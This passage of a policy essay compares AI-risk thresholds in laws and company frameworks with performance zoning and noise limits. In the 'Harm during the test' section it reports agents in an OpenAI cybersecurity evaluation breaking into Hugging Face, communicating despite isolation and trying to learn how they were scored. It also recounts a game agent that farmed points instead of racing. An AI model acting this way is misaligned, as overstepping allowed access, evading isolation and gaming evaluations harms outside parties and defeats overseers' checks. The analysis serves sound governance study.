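Revenue is a poor measure of danger, and legislators use it to spare small companies the cost of compliance. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised the bill partly for that exemption. The cutoff can still produce results like the one O'Harrow mocked, in which hiring a sixth employee reclassified a laundry as an industry. If two companies train identical models, but one earns $499 million a year and the other $501 million, only the second has to publish a framework.

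### What the laws ask developers to write

SB 53 also quantifies the harm, defining catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The statute therefore sets figures for what goes into a model and for the damage that might result, but not for the capability that connects them. Developers set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their own frameworks, as eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* explains, and describe there how they test for those capabilities and what they will do about them.

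This makes SB 53 mainly a management-based regulation, which requires a firm to plan for, document and check its own risks. The approach came from the companies' own voluntary frameworks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes these frameworks as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the legal requirements and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may go further. The company argued that a federal law should likewise require disclosure without prescribing technical methods that might soon be out of date.

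The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about what a threshold should look like. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter define tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable, be defined in terms of capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Developers also estimate when they will reach the next tier. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template based largely on this chapter, with headings for the decision to accept a risk and for the timeline to higher tiers.

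The Code requires measurable tiers but lets each developer choose the measure. A similar zoning ordinance would tell each factory to choose its own noise scale, mark several levels on it, and set one of them above any noise the factory had ever made. The requirement has some value because a developer must describe the next danger before its models reach it. But two signatories can comply fully with tiers that nobody can compare.

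### Three thresholds for biological weapons

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies. The policies do not all cover the same risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. OpenAI's three main categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in its compliance framework instead. The 1955 zoning ordinances had similar gaps, but most at least set numerical limits on smoke and noise.

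For known weapons, Anthropic keeps its "significantly help" standard. The full wording covers help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and only with weapons that have serious potential for catastrophic damage. For novel weapons, the company asks whether a model can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing them. Footnotes specify that the weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, and the experts number in the hundreds worldwide. The baseline is what the team could do in a world with no AI models better than those of 2023.

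OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability, High, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, which could open unprecedented new ones. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can help actors with low to medium resources in a way that adds expected harm on a severe scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes DeepMind's misuse thresholds as qualitative and notes that the framework omits details of the analysis behind them.

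The dates set the baseline for measuring a model's help, much as a reference pressure does for decibels. "Help" is the difference between what someone can do with the model and what they could do without it, so its size depends on which other tools they are assumed to have. If the baseline moved forward every year to include the latest public models, each new model would add only a little help and might never cross the threshold. Fixing the baseline at 2021 or 2023 prevents this, but the companies have not agreed on one year.

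None of the three frameworks gives a test score that would determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, found no details of the capability evaluations in that version.

Anthropic's policy used to be more exact. The 2023 version set the computation for elicitation at 1 percent and included a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model reached the dangerous level. In October 2024 the company dropped both figures, arguing that fixed methods went out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to justify a precise buffer. It also replaced prespecified tests with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The 2026 rewrite dropped lists of controls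 for future capability levels, which Anthropic had found too rigid. In replacing numbers with arguments, Anthropic went the opposite way from the zoning drafters of the 1950s, who were adopting numerical standards. Its reasons are respectable, since O'Harrow also warned against precise standards that rest on poor measurements, but the change leaves outsiders with less to check.

The safeguards differ too. At the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain safeguards including classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges), access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. For novel weapons, it would apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and a Critical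 model also needs safeguards during development. According to the commentary, the framework had not yet specified the Critical safeguards.

Meta's framework comes closest to the zoning penalty of exclusion. As the Future of Life Institute summarizes it, the company may release a model with moderate risk, does not release one with high risk, and stops development at critical risk. In its first policy, Anthropic also promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Under its current policy, it promises to delay highly capable models if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. The company's reason for these conditions is that a pause by one developer could leave frontier development to less careful ones. A factory could make the same argument about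 a noise limit that neighboring factories ignored, which is why a city imposes the limit on all of them.

### One model from training to release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos is for vetted users and blocks fewer.

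The first step is the compute trigger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the model, describes the training data and process but does not give the number of operations, so a reader cannot compare the model with the 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ threshold. But Anthropic names SB 53 and the EU Code among the regimes that its compliance framework serves, and it tested the model against that framework, which suggests that it regards the model as covered.

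The second step is testing. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic sets marks of "notable capability". The results were:

| Test | Mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks (known weapons) | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images (known weapons) | Average expert score of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening (known weapons) | All five criteria for all ten pathogens | All five for one pathogen |
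| Predicting and designing RNA sequences (novel weapons) | Average above the 75th percentile of human participants | Exceeded |
| Predicting whether modified virus shells assemble (novel weapons) | Average above a standard protein model | Exceeded |

These marks resemble zoning limits, but crossing one has no automatic effect. The model did not reach the mark for evading DNA screening, but Anthropic still treated it as having crossed the threshold for known weapons. The company wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident either way. As a precaution, it treated the model the same way it had treated earlier, generally less capable models.

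For novel weapons, by contrast, the model exceeded the marks on both automated tests, but Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. The company describes the tests as necessary but insufficient and relied heavily on human experts. Biologists who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. They found that it accepted weak plans, made errors that only a specialist would catch and seldom produced novel ideas. In another exercise, however, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease, and the graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists'. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic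 accepted that generalists could largely close the gap in this scenario, but noted that specialists still caught technical problems the model missed.

The decision may well have been right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed when Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the next version two months later. But he asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The marks in the September card can't be that number, because the model had already passed them. They served as evidence for a judgment instead of as a rule. A Chicago noise limit would have worked the same way if an inspector had measured a factory above the limit in every octave band and then cleared it because three engineers thought the noise was minor.

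The third step is choosing safeguards. Anthropic applied the protections for known weapons to Fable 5.1. It also restricted some advanced biology research, as it had with the previous Mythos model, even though it had concluded that Fable 5.1 was below the threshold for novel weapons. A developer that writes its own rule can add safeguards below the threshold and later remove them, whereas a zoning inspector could not normally order a silencer for a factory that complied with the noise limit.

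The testers measured at more than one point. For tasks that the model tended to refuse, they used an earlier version without safeguards, while the automated tests for novel weapons used the final Mythos version. Anthropic separately tried to break the safeguards on Fable. Clarkstown's zoning similarly distinguishes between checking smoke at the chimney and vibration at the lot line. A test without safeguards measures what the model can do, and a test of the public version measures what the public can get from it. Both are useful, but the first is the better guide to the harm if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model.

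OpenAI also treats an uncertain result as crossing the threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), the company announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is stricter than requiring an inspector to demonstrate a violation. It also makes the actual trigger the point at which the company's experts stop feeling sure, which no framework specifies.

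### A numerical limit on the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research contains numbers. The company considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research plausibly contributed much to the doubling.

The definition of doubling avoids the mistake zoning drafters made with percentages of decibels. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computation they use and the efficiency of their algorithms, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' gains in one year, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

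Anthropic revised the threshold several times to reach this version. In April 2026, it clarified that the doubling referred to progress, not productivity. In July, it clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up research but other causes slow it down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged, because the threshold is meant to capture progress that feeds on itself. The company admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, it had written of an earlier version that ruling out that this threshold had been crossed required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

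The threshold is a clear number, but measuring progress against it requires two judgments. The first is how fast progress would have been without AI, using both an expected rate and the fastest rate over at least three earlier generations of models. The second is how much of the gain to attribute to AI rather than to extra staff or computers. The equivalent in zoning would be a limit on the noise a factory adds to a street that is getting louder anyway.

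The rule also lets the company measure at two different times, because it covers both a doubling the company has observed and one it expects. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold. It said that it had seen no sustained doubling it could attribute to AI and that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, judged it plausible that the models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

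The two times of measurement then produced different answers. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, put the model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. Mowshowitz objected to the card's conclusion.

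Whether a model or the company itself has crossed the threshold affects what the company has to do. Under its policy, a heavily redacted risk report needs outside review if it covers a model that crosses the threshold. It is less clear whether the report needs that review when the company has crossed the threshold but none of its released models has.

### The parts side by side

The table pairs the parts of an AI rule with those of a performance-zoning ordinance. The pairings are inferences from the two sets of rules.

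| Part | Performance zoning | AI laws and company frameworks | What AI rules lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Land uses in a mapped district | Models above 10²⁵ operations (EU) or developers above 10²⁶ (California), with a $500 million revenue line for some state duties | Little; this is the most exact part |
| Quantity | Noise, smoke, dust or density | Help with a weapon, skill at cyberattacks, pace of AI research | An agreed list of capabilities |
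| Unit | Decibels, Ringelmann numbers, pounds per acre | Test scores, expert ratings, multiples of past progress | A standard unit |
| Limit | 46 decibels between 600 and 1,200 cycles per second at a Chicago residence boundary | Mostly phrases such as "significantly help"; a doubling of progress for Anthropic's research threshold | A numerical limit in most domains |
| Instrument | Sound meter, smoke chart, site survey | Tests and expert panels that each developer selects | A common instrument |
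| Point of measurement | Source, lot line or district boundary | Various versions of a model, usually before release; sometimes a forecast | A rule on which version and which date count |
| Corrections | Fixed decibel adjustments for hammering, hums and short running times | Precaution when a result is uncertain | A fixed margin; Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer |
| Consequence | The use may not operate in the district | Safeguards, restricted access or, less often, a halt | A statutory safeguard for each capability level |
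| Author of the limit | The city | The developer | A limit from someone other than the regulated company |

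## Whether the measured quantity stands for the harm

A regulator who cannot measure a harm directly, or in time, has to limit a proxy. A good proxy has a known relation to the harm, so that a lower reading reliably means less harm, and it covers the main route by which the harm reaches people. A city can measure machinery noise to the nearest decibel and still do little for its residents if the noise that keeps them awake comes from trucks.

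*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses "governance misspecification" to describe legal rules that rely unsuccessfully on a proxy. The phrase comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI wanted an AI agent to win a boat race in a video game, but rewarded it for points, which were easier to count. Instead of racing, the agent drove in circles to collect bonuses, crashing into other boats.

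A legal proxy can be overinclusive, covering harmless conduct, or underinclusive, missing harmful conduct. Most workable rules are both to some degree. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour prohibits some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but police can enforce it more consistently than an instruction to drive safely. A proxy can therefore be acceptable despite a few errors in borderline cases, but not if it misses most of the harm.

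### Machinery and traffic

O'Harrow had doubts about noise limits when he proposed them. New York's 1930 noise survey had found factory noise objectionable in only 1 percent of cases, and O'Harrow reported that later surveys agreed. He estimated that machinery made objectionable noise at about 5 percent of factories. The rest of the noise problem came from trucks, locomotives, box cars and employees driving to and from their shifts. He also estimated that no more than 20 percent of factories might be objectionable for any of their machinery, odor, fire risk, sewage, dust, gases or glare, but he put the figure for traffic at practically 100 percent.

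Apart from the surveys, these were one planner's estimates, but he had also attended zoning hearings where neighbors objected to traffic more than to anything else. None of the 11 ordinances that the American Society of Planning Officials reviewed four years later set a standard for traffic. The drafters had limited the effects that engineers could measure with a meter or a chart. Their noise limits were still worth having, since some factories were too loud, but noise was a minor cause of the harm.

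O'Harrow considered using the number of employees as a proxy for traffic noise, but saw that nobody could reasonably accept a plant with 100 employees and refuse one with 101. He suggested limiting the density instead, for example to 20 employees per acre, which would at least spread the traffic out. A plant with 101 employees would then need a twentieth of an acre more than a plant with 100.

Every numerical limit has a cutoff like this, and the cutoff is easier to defend when something changes there. One more commuter changes nothing that a neighbor would notice. The lowest concentration of a gas that people can smell seems a better place for a limit, because below it there is no odor to complain about. But a city could measure the gas perfectly and still not know whether anyone would smell it, because the authorities in the manual that Clarkstown used disagreed about where that point was.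 Their figures for hydrogen sulfide differed by a factor of 40. For pyridine, another foul-smelling chemical, the manual gave six figures from 0.00032 to 10 parts per million, a more than 30,000-fold range.

The same reading can also stand for several harms. According to the manual, sulfur dioxide injures plants at 0.4 parts per million over seven hours, and people begin to smell it at 3. Factories could expose their workers to 10, but that limit assumed an eight-hour day and a five-day week, and nobody had worked out a safe level for neighbors who breathed the gas around the clock. Center Line's limit, an average of 0.3 with one hour allowed at 0.5, was far below the workplace limit but only just protected the plants.

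### A hum that the meter discounts

An A-weighted noise limit can also allow loud low-frequency noise. A steady 75-decibel hum at 63 hertz (cycles per second) reads about 49 on an A-weighted meter, because A-weighting subtracts about 26 decibels at that frequency. The hum would meet a night limit of 50 A-weighted decibels (dBA) but exceed the 72-decibel limit that Chicago proposed in 1955 for the lowest octave band at a residence boundary.

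The discount is reasonable because people hear low tones poorly, but low frequencies get into houses more easily than high ones. Nelson Acoustics' *Prince William County Noise Ordinance Update* (2025), a memorandum for a Virginia county with many data centers, estimates that a typical wood-frame house with its windows slightly open removes 25 decibels at 1,000 hertz but only 15 at 63 hertz. Indoors, the hum would still be at 60 decibels, and the house would have filtered out most of the higher sounds that might have masked it.

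Data centers produce a lot of this noise. Their compressors, pumps and fans run almost continuously, as the American Planning Association's *Managing AI Build-Out in a Winner-Take-Most World* explains. The first gap in Prince William County's law was an exemption from the night limits for commercial heating and cooling equipment, a simpler problem than the choice of scale. Data centers were therefore technically in compliance while residents complained to the police, according to Bristow Beat's *County Updates Noise Ordinance as 'First Step' to Quiet Data Centers*. The county temporarily lifted the exemption in 2023. Potomac Local's *Prince William Supervisors Amend Noise Ordinance Extending Sunset Clause* (2025) reports that the supervisors extended the change to February 2026 so that staff could study the noise.

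That left data centers subject to the general night limit of 55 dBA, which the county had written for intermittent suburban noise. Nelson Acoustics calculated the effect of a machine running constantly at that limit. Engineers rate long-term noise by a day-night level, an average that adds 10 decibels to noise at night. The version in the memorandum also adds 5 on weekends. A constant 55 dBA has a day-night level of 62, and a moderate amount of low-frequency noise raises the effective figure to 65. Under the standards the firm used, anything above 55 is incompatible with suburban living. At 65, the firm forecast that 25 percent of suburban residents would be highly annoyed in the long term, and 40 percent while the noise was new.

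The firm recommended separate limits for nine octave bands. At night, the limits ran from 60 decibels in the band around 31.5 hertz to 30 decibels in the band around 8,000 hertz. The limit at 63 hertz was 55 decibels, so the 75-decibel hum would have exceeded it by 20.

### What the better meter found

Complaints about the noise continued even after the units of measurement improved. In April 2025, David Nelson placed meters for several days near data centers beside the Great Oak neighborhood. *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring* (Nelson, 2025) reports that the A-weighted levels were almost identical at each pair of sites and rose and fell with the traffic. The C-weighted levels, which discount low frequencies much less, differed between the sites and did not always follow the traffic. Nelson inferred that the A-weighted readings came from cars and that the C-weighted readings came partly from the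 data centers.

He also found a constant tone at 55 hertz at every location. He estimated that it reached about 39 decibels indoors, or less than 15 dBA, far below the 30 dBA recommended for sleep. He still thought it was probably audible there and potentially annoying. This is the same gap as in the worked example, but in a real neighborhood.

But the data center's apparent share of the low-frequency noise did not exceed the octave-band criteria either. The clearest violation was a strong 90-hertz tone that began at about 3 a.m. on weekdays, which Nelson had been told came from a rail yard. The residents had a real complaint about the hum, but the largest readings near their homes came from transport, which would not have surprised O'Harrow.

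Sound readings do not capture all of the harm. Nelson Acoustics's list of the causes of annoyance includes the history of a noise, what people expect it to become, and how the operator has dealt with them. The firm also associates a rise of 5 decibels above the level people are used to with widespread complaints, so a reading that is harmless beside a highway can be intolerable in a quiet suburb. Because a violation would be a crime, the firm set its limits at the point where noise becomes incompatible with residential living, and it warned the county that a data center could comply and still annoy people.

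The county then weakened the proposal. According to a staff report quoted in Turner's *The thousand-dollar line* (2026), a commentary based on Virginia's noise rules and county records, the 18 recommended values, nine for day and nine for night, would rise by 6 decibels, doubling the permitted sound pressure. On October 28, 2025, the supervisors voted 5–2 to enforce a C-weighted limit and keep the octave bands as advice, according to Citizen Portal's *Prince William adopts new noise rules for data centers* (2025), an AI-written summary of the meeting. The C-weighted scale registers the hum because it subtracts less than a decibel at 63 hertz, so the 75-decibel example reads about 74. An earlier draft from Prince William County (2025) set residential night limits of 60 decibels on the C-weighted scale and 47 on the A-weighted scale. The hum would have exceeded the first limit by 14 decibels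 and the second by 2.

Most of Virginia has not gone that far. Turner counted 73 noise rules in the state that could apply to a data center. Forty set no numerical limit, and only eight mention tonal sound. In 2016, staff in neighboring Loudoun County estimated that regulating tonal noise would cost $1,000 for software and training, but warned that it might put the county at a disadvantage in attracting data centers. The county did not regulate it. Turner advocates stricter rules, but the staff report supports his point that the county knew its measurements did not capture tonal noise.

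Even groups that want strict noise limits tend to write them in A-weighted decibels (dBA), a scale that discounts low frequencies. The AI Now Institute's *Set Permissible Noise Levels* cites Divide County, North Dakota, as having the strictest ordinance for data centers, with a nighttime limit of 45 dBA. A 63-hertz hum at 70 decibels would measure about 44 dBA and comply. The institute also says that limits should cover low-frequency noise, which would require a second scale or separate limits for octave bands.

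### Training computation as a proxy

The compute thresholds in AI law are less directly related to harm than any decibel reading, because they measure the computation used to train a model. More computation steadily reduces a model's errors in predicting its data. As errors fall, the model's abilities usually improve, but unevenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, which could barely add or multiply until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations and then improved sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Whether a model's abilities lead to harm depends on what people do with it.

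The article still considers computation the best first filter available. Developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it afterward, for example from the chip-hours a cloud company bills. A computation threshold is hard to evade because a developer who cuts computation usually gets a weaker model. Computation at the frontier also costs so much that a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

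Zoning has a similar filter for data centers. Fairfax County, Virginia, requires a discretionary permit for one in a commercial district if its floor area exceeds 40,000 square feet. Floor area is on the plans and identifies the buildings that deserve a closer look, though it doesn't itself cause noise. To judge the noise, the county requires a noise study from every applicant, whatever the size of the building. The parallel with compute thresholds is an inference, and it suggests using the number of operations to decide which models to examine and the results of the examination to decide what the developer must do.

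The main objection is that the relation between computation and ability keeps changing. According to research cited in the article, better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the training computation would. At that rate, abilities that take 10²⁶ operations today, the American threshold, would take 10²⁵, the European one, in about two and a half years. Improvements made after training, such as better prompting and access to tools, can add as much ability as 5 to 30 times more training computation, while using very little computation themselves. Developers can also let a model compute for longer each time it answers, which the training figure does not include. Some specialized biology models could be dangerous even though they need far less computation than a general-purpose model.

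American export controls on supercomputers had this problem in the 1990s. As *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts, the government defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit was 195 in 1991. Ordinary computers kept overtaking it, so officials raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996, and 85,000 by the end of 2000. By then the limit hardly mattered, because buyers could link cheap, unrestricted computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet the government kept the metric until 2006.

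The rule fit its purpose well at first but became overinclusive as fast computers became common. According to the article, more harmless models will cross compute thresholds as computation gets cheaper, and more capable models will stay below them as algorithms improve. Companies can also design products to fit a limit. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and sold them there. The Commerce Department closed that gap a year later.

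When the threshold only triggers an examination, missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some paperwork and testing, whereas a dangerous model below it may not be examined at all. The European Commission's power to designate models below 10²⁵ operations therefore matters, and a legislature that relies on computation alone should want a similar power. Some researchers would instead adjust the threshold for algorithmic progress, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but they have no agreed way to calculate the adjustment.

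### From test scores to help in a laboratory

A capability threshold skips the first links and measures ability more directly, but it is still a proxy. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast capability thresholds with the limits in older industries, which combine how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable.

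A capability threshold mainly establishes that a harm is possible. It often leaves out conditions such as how many people want to build a weapon and what other obstacles they face. Without those conditions, the threshold does not connect safeguards to a particular accident, so developers find it harder to justify a given set of safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues also consider capability thresholds a poor fit for harms that performance tests do not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

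Researchers can test by experiment whether a model that scores well on biology tests helps a beginner do biology, which is one part of the connection between scores and harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks chosen to represent virology skills. One group could use leading AI models and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

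Models of that generation looked much more capable on a written test. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) asks practical questions, many with images. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent. In the laboratory, most beginners failed with or without such a model, although someone who went by the test alone might have expected a beginner with one to outperform an expert.

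Novices gained far more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests the novices were not getting the most out of them. Written tests therefore seem to be a fair proxy for how much a model helps with planning and analysis, but a poor one for how much it helps with work that requires manual skill.

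None of this shows that the models of late 2026 are safe. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has since scored 58 percent on virology questions with the same expert average. The trial was also too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, which could matter a great deal if even one success were catastrophic. And it tested beginners, whereas Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns funded teams with trained scientists. The trial does establish that nobody can convert a test score into a degree of real-world help without an experiment of this kind, and developers release new models faster than anyone can run one. Noise consultants, by contrast, have tables that show how many residents a given noise level will annoy.

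### Whether safety belongs to the model

Some critics think that measuring the model is a mistake in principle. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in their essay "AI safety is not a model property". *How should AI be regulated?* summarizes the essay and gives two of their reasons. Users can get around the protections that developers build into a model, so a duty to make the model safe may not stop serious criminals. The same protections can also hinder legitimate users.

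The same message asking customers to confirm a payment could come from their bank or from a thief committing fraud, and no test of the model that wrote it could distinguish the two uses. The AI researcher Andrew Ng makes a similar point about electric motors, which are used in blenders, dialysis machines and guided bombs. He would regulate those products rather than the motor.

Anthropic's practice partly supports the critics. Since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, the difference in risk between them comes from their safeguards and customers.

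The reply is that some capabilities are dangerous in most settings. A motor is harmless in nearly all the products that contain it, but a city regulates an acetylene bottling plant without waiting to see what customers do with the gas. Detailed help with a novel pathogen has few legitimate users, and a single misuse could kill a great many people. Product rules also depend on having a product maker to inspect. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download them, remove the protections and run the model in private. No product maker is then involved, which leaves mainly the model's own abilities to regulate.

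Rules for applications are better suited to persuasive writing, medical advice and hiring, where the ability has wide uses and authorities can identify the company that deploys it. Thresholds for models are better suited to abilities that someone could use to cause a catastrophe before the authorities could find and stop them. Cyberattacks are harder to place because the same skill at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and which group benefits more depends on who gets access first.

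### Capability as a hazard

Fire insurers had to deal with a similar dispute, and their rating schedule had a place for both answers. In O'Harrow's account, the schedule started from a base rate for the city and adjusted it for four things:

- Construction: how well the building resists fire.
- Occupancy: how dangerous the activity inside is, whatever the building and the neighborhood.
- Exposure: what nearby hazards could set the building alight.
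- Condition: how well the occupants maintain it once it is in use.

A capability threshold works like the occupancy factor, because it rates what a model could do regardless of setting. Safeguards then correspond to construction, and a developer's monitoring after release corresponds to condition. Exposure has to be reversed, as O'Harrow reversed it for zoning, to mean the danger a new plant would bring to its neighbors. For AI, it would cover who can use the model and which systems or people they could reach with it. These pairings are inferences, but they show why "safety is a property of the deployment" and "some models are dangerous" can both be true. An insurer has to look at both the acetylene and the walls to avoid overcharging a well-built plant and to know what the walls must withstand.

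O'Harrow left a plant's condition out of his proposed standard because nobody could judge its housekeeping before it opened. AI rules need to cover the condition of a model's safeguards, because classifiers and access controls work only while the developer maintains them. A model's rating on the day of release may therefore not hold a month later.

A capability threshold is thus more like a hazard standard than an emission standard, which affects what counts as evidence for it. Under an emission standard, if the meters read low and the neighbors still can't sleep, officials learn within weeks that they chose the wrong quantity, as Prince William County did. Hazard standards rarely get such a correction. A tank farm can go ten years without a fire and still be dangerous, and ten years without an AI-assisted epidemic would be little evidence that developers had set their biology thresholds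 in the right place. The proxy therefore needs testing in other ways, through trials like those in biology and studies of near misses.

The analogy also helps to identify which AI harms belong under a capability threshold. Some harms are closer to emissions because they occur in ordinary use, where an inspector can sample the results and count the errors. Examples are a hiring system that rejects qualified applicants and a chatbot that gives false medical advice. A limit on the error rate would fit these harms better than a threshold for what the model can do.

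### Harm during the test

A city applies a storage limit from the first delivery, because gasoline is dangerous as soon as it is in the tank. Developers usually check capability thresholds shortly before release, which proved too late in at least one case. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation when its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents took part, that they had been communicating although they were supposed to be isolated, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

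The agents harmed an outside company before anyone had finished measuring what they could do. Unlike a noise measurement, a capability test can in effect increase what it measures, because evaluators try to bring out a model's full ability, often with its safeguards removed. The test may therefore be the most dangerous moment before release. O'Harrow's party wall is a closer precedent than noise measurement. A laboratory that exposes a wall to a 2,000-degree fire can't rely on the wall to contain the fire, because the laboratory is testing whether the wall will hold.

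The same logic applies to AI evaluations. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, but a tester does not know a model's level until the test ends. Containment therefore has to be in place before the first measurement and strong enough for the highest level the model might plausibly reach.

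## Harm from many sources that each meet the limit

Suppose a city measures the right quantity and limits each factory to 60 decibels at the nearest house. If four factories each produce exactly 60 decibels at the same house, all four comply, but the house gets 66. Sounds from separate machines add as energy, so *n* equal sources at level *L* produce a total of *L* + 10 log₁₀(*n*), the formula given by Errede in *Physics 406 Acoustical Physics of Music*. The total is 3 decibels higher with two sources than with one, 6 higher with four and 10 higher with ten. To keep the house at 60, the city would have to limit each of the four factories to 54.

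The formula assumes that the sounds are uncorrelated, so their peaks do not line up. If they did, the pressures would add instead of the energies, and four sources at 60 decibels would produce 72 decibels. Noise from separate factories rarely lines up this way, but many AI systems are copies of one model and can fail at the same time.

When a limit is set relative to existing levels, the total can drift upward as sources are added. Under the New South Wales EPA's *Noise Policy for Industry* in Australia, a new noise is generally acceptable if it is no more than 5 decibels above the background. But a plant that runs steadily becomes part of the background. On a street with a background of 40 decibels, the first plant may produce 45, which brings the total to about 46. The second may then produce 51, which brings it to about 52. To prevent this, the policy sets a separate target for all industrial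 noise combined. AI companies avoided a similar drift by fixing the baseline for a model's "help" at 2021 or 2023.

### Runoff per acre and per home

A density limit can even increase the total it is supposed to reduce. Researchers had found that streams tend to deteriorate once hard surfaces cover about 10 percent of a watershed, the land that drains into a stream. Many communities applied this finding to individual building sites and zoned them for few homes per acre. Richards (2006), in *Protecting Water Resources with Higher-Density Development*, tested that approach for the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency by modeling storm runoff from houses at three densities in a watershed of 10,000 acres:

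| | 1 home per acre | 4 homes per acre | 8 homes per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard surface on the site | 20% | 38% | 65% |
| Runoff per acre (cubic feet a year) | 18,700 | 24,800 | 39,600 |
| Runoff per home (cubic feet a year) | 18,700 | 6,200 | 4,950 |
| Land needed for 10,000 homes (acres) | 10,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Runoff from 10,000 homes (cubic feet a year) | 187 million | 62 million | 49.5 million |
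| Hard surface across the watershed | 20% | 9.5% | 8.1% |

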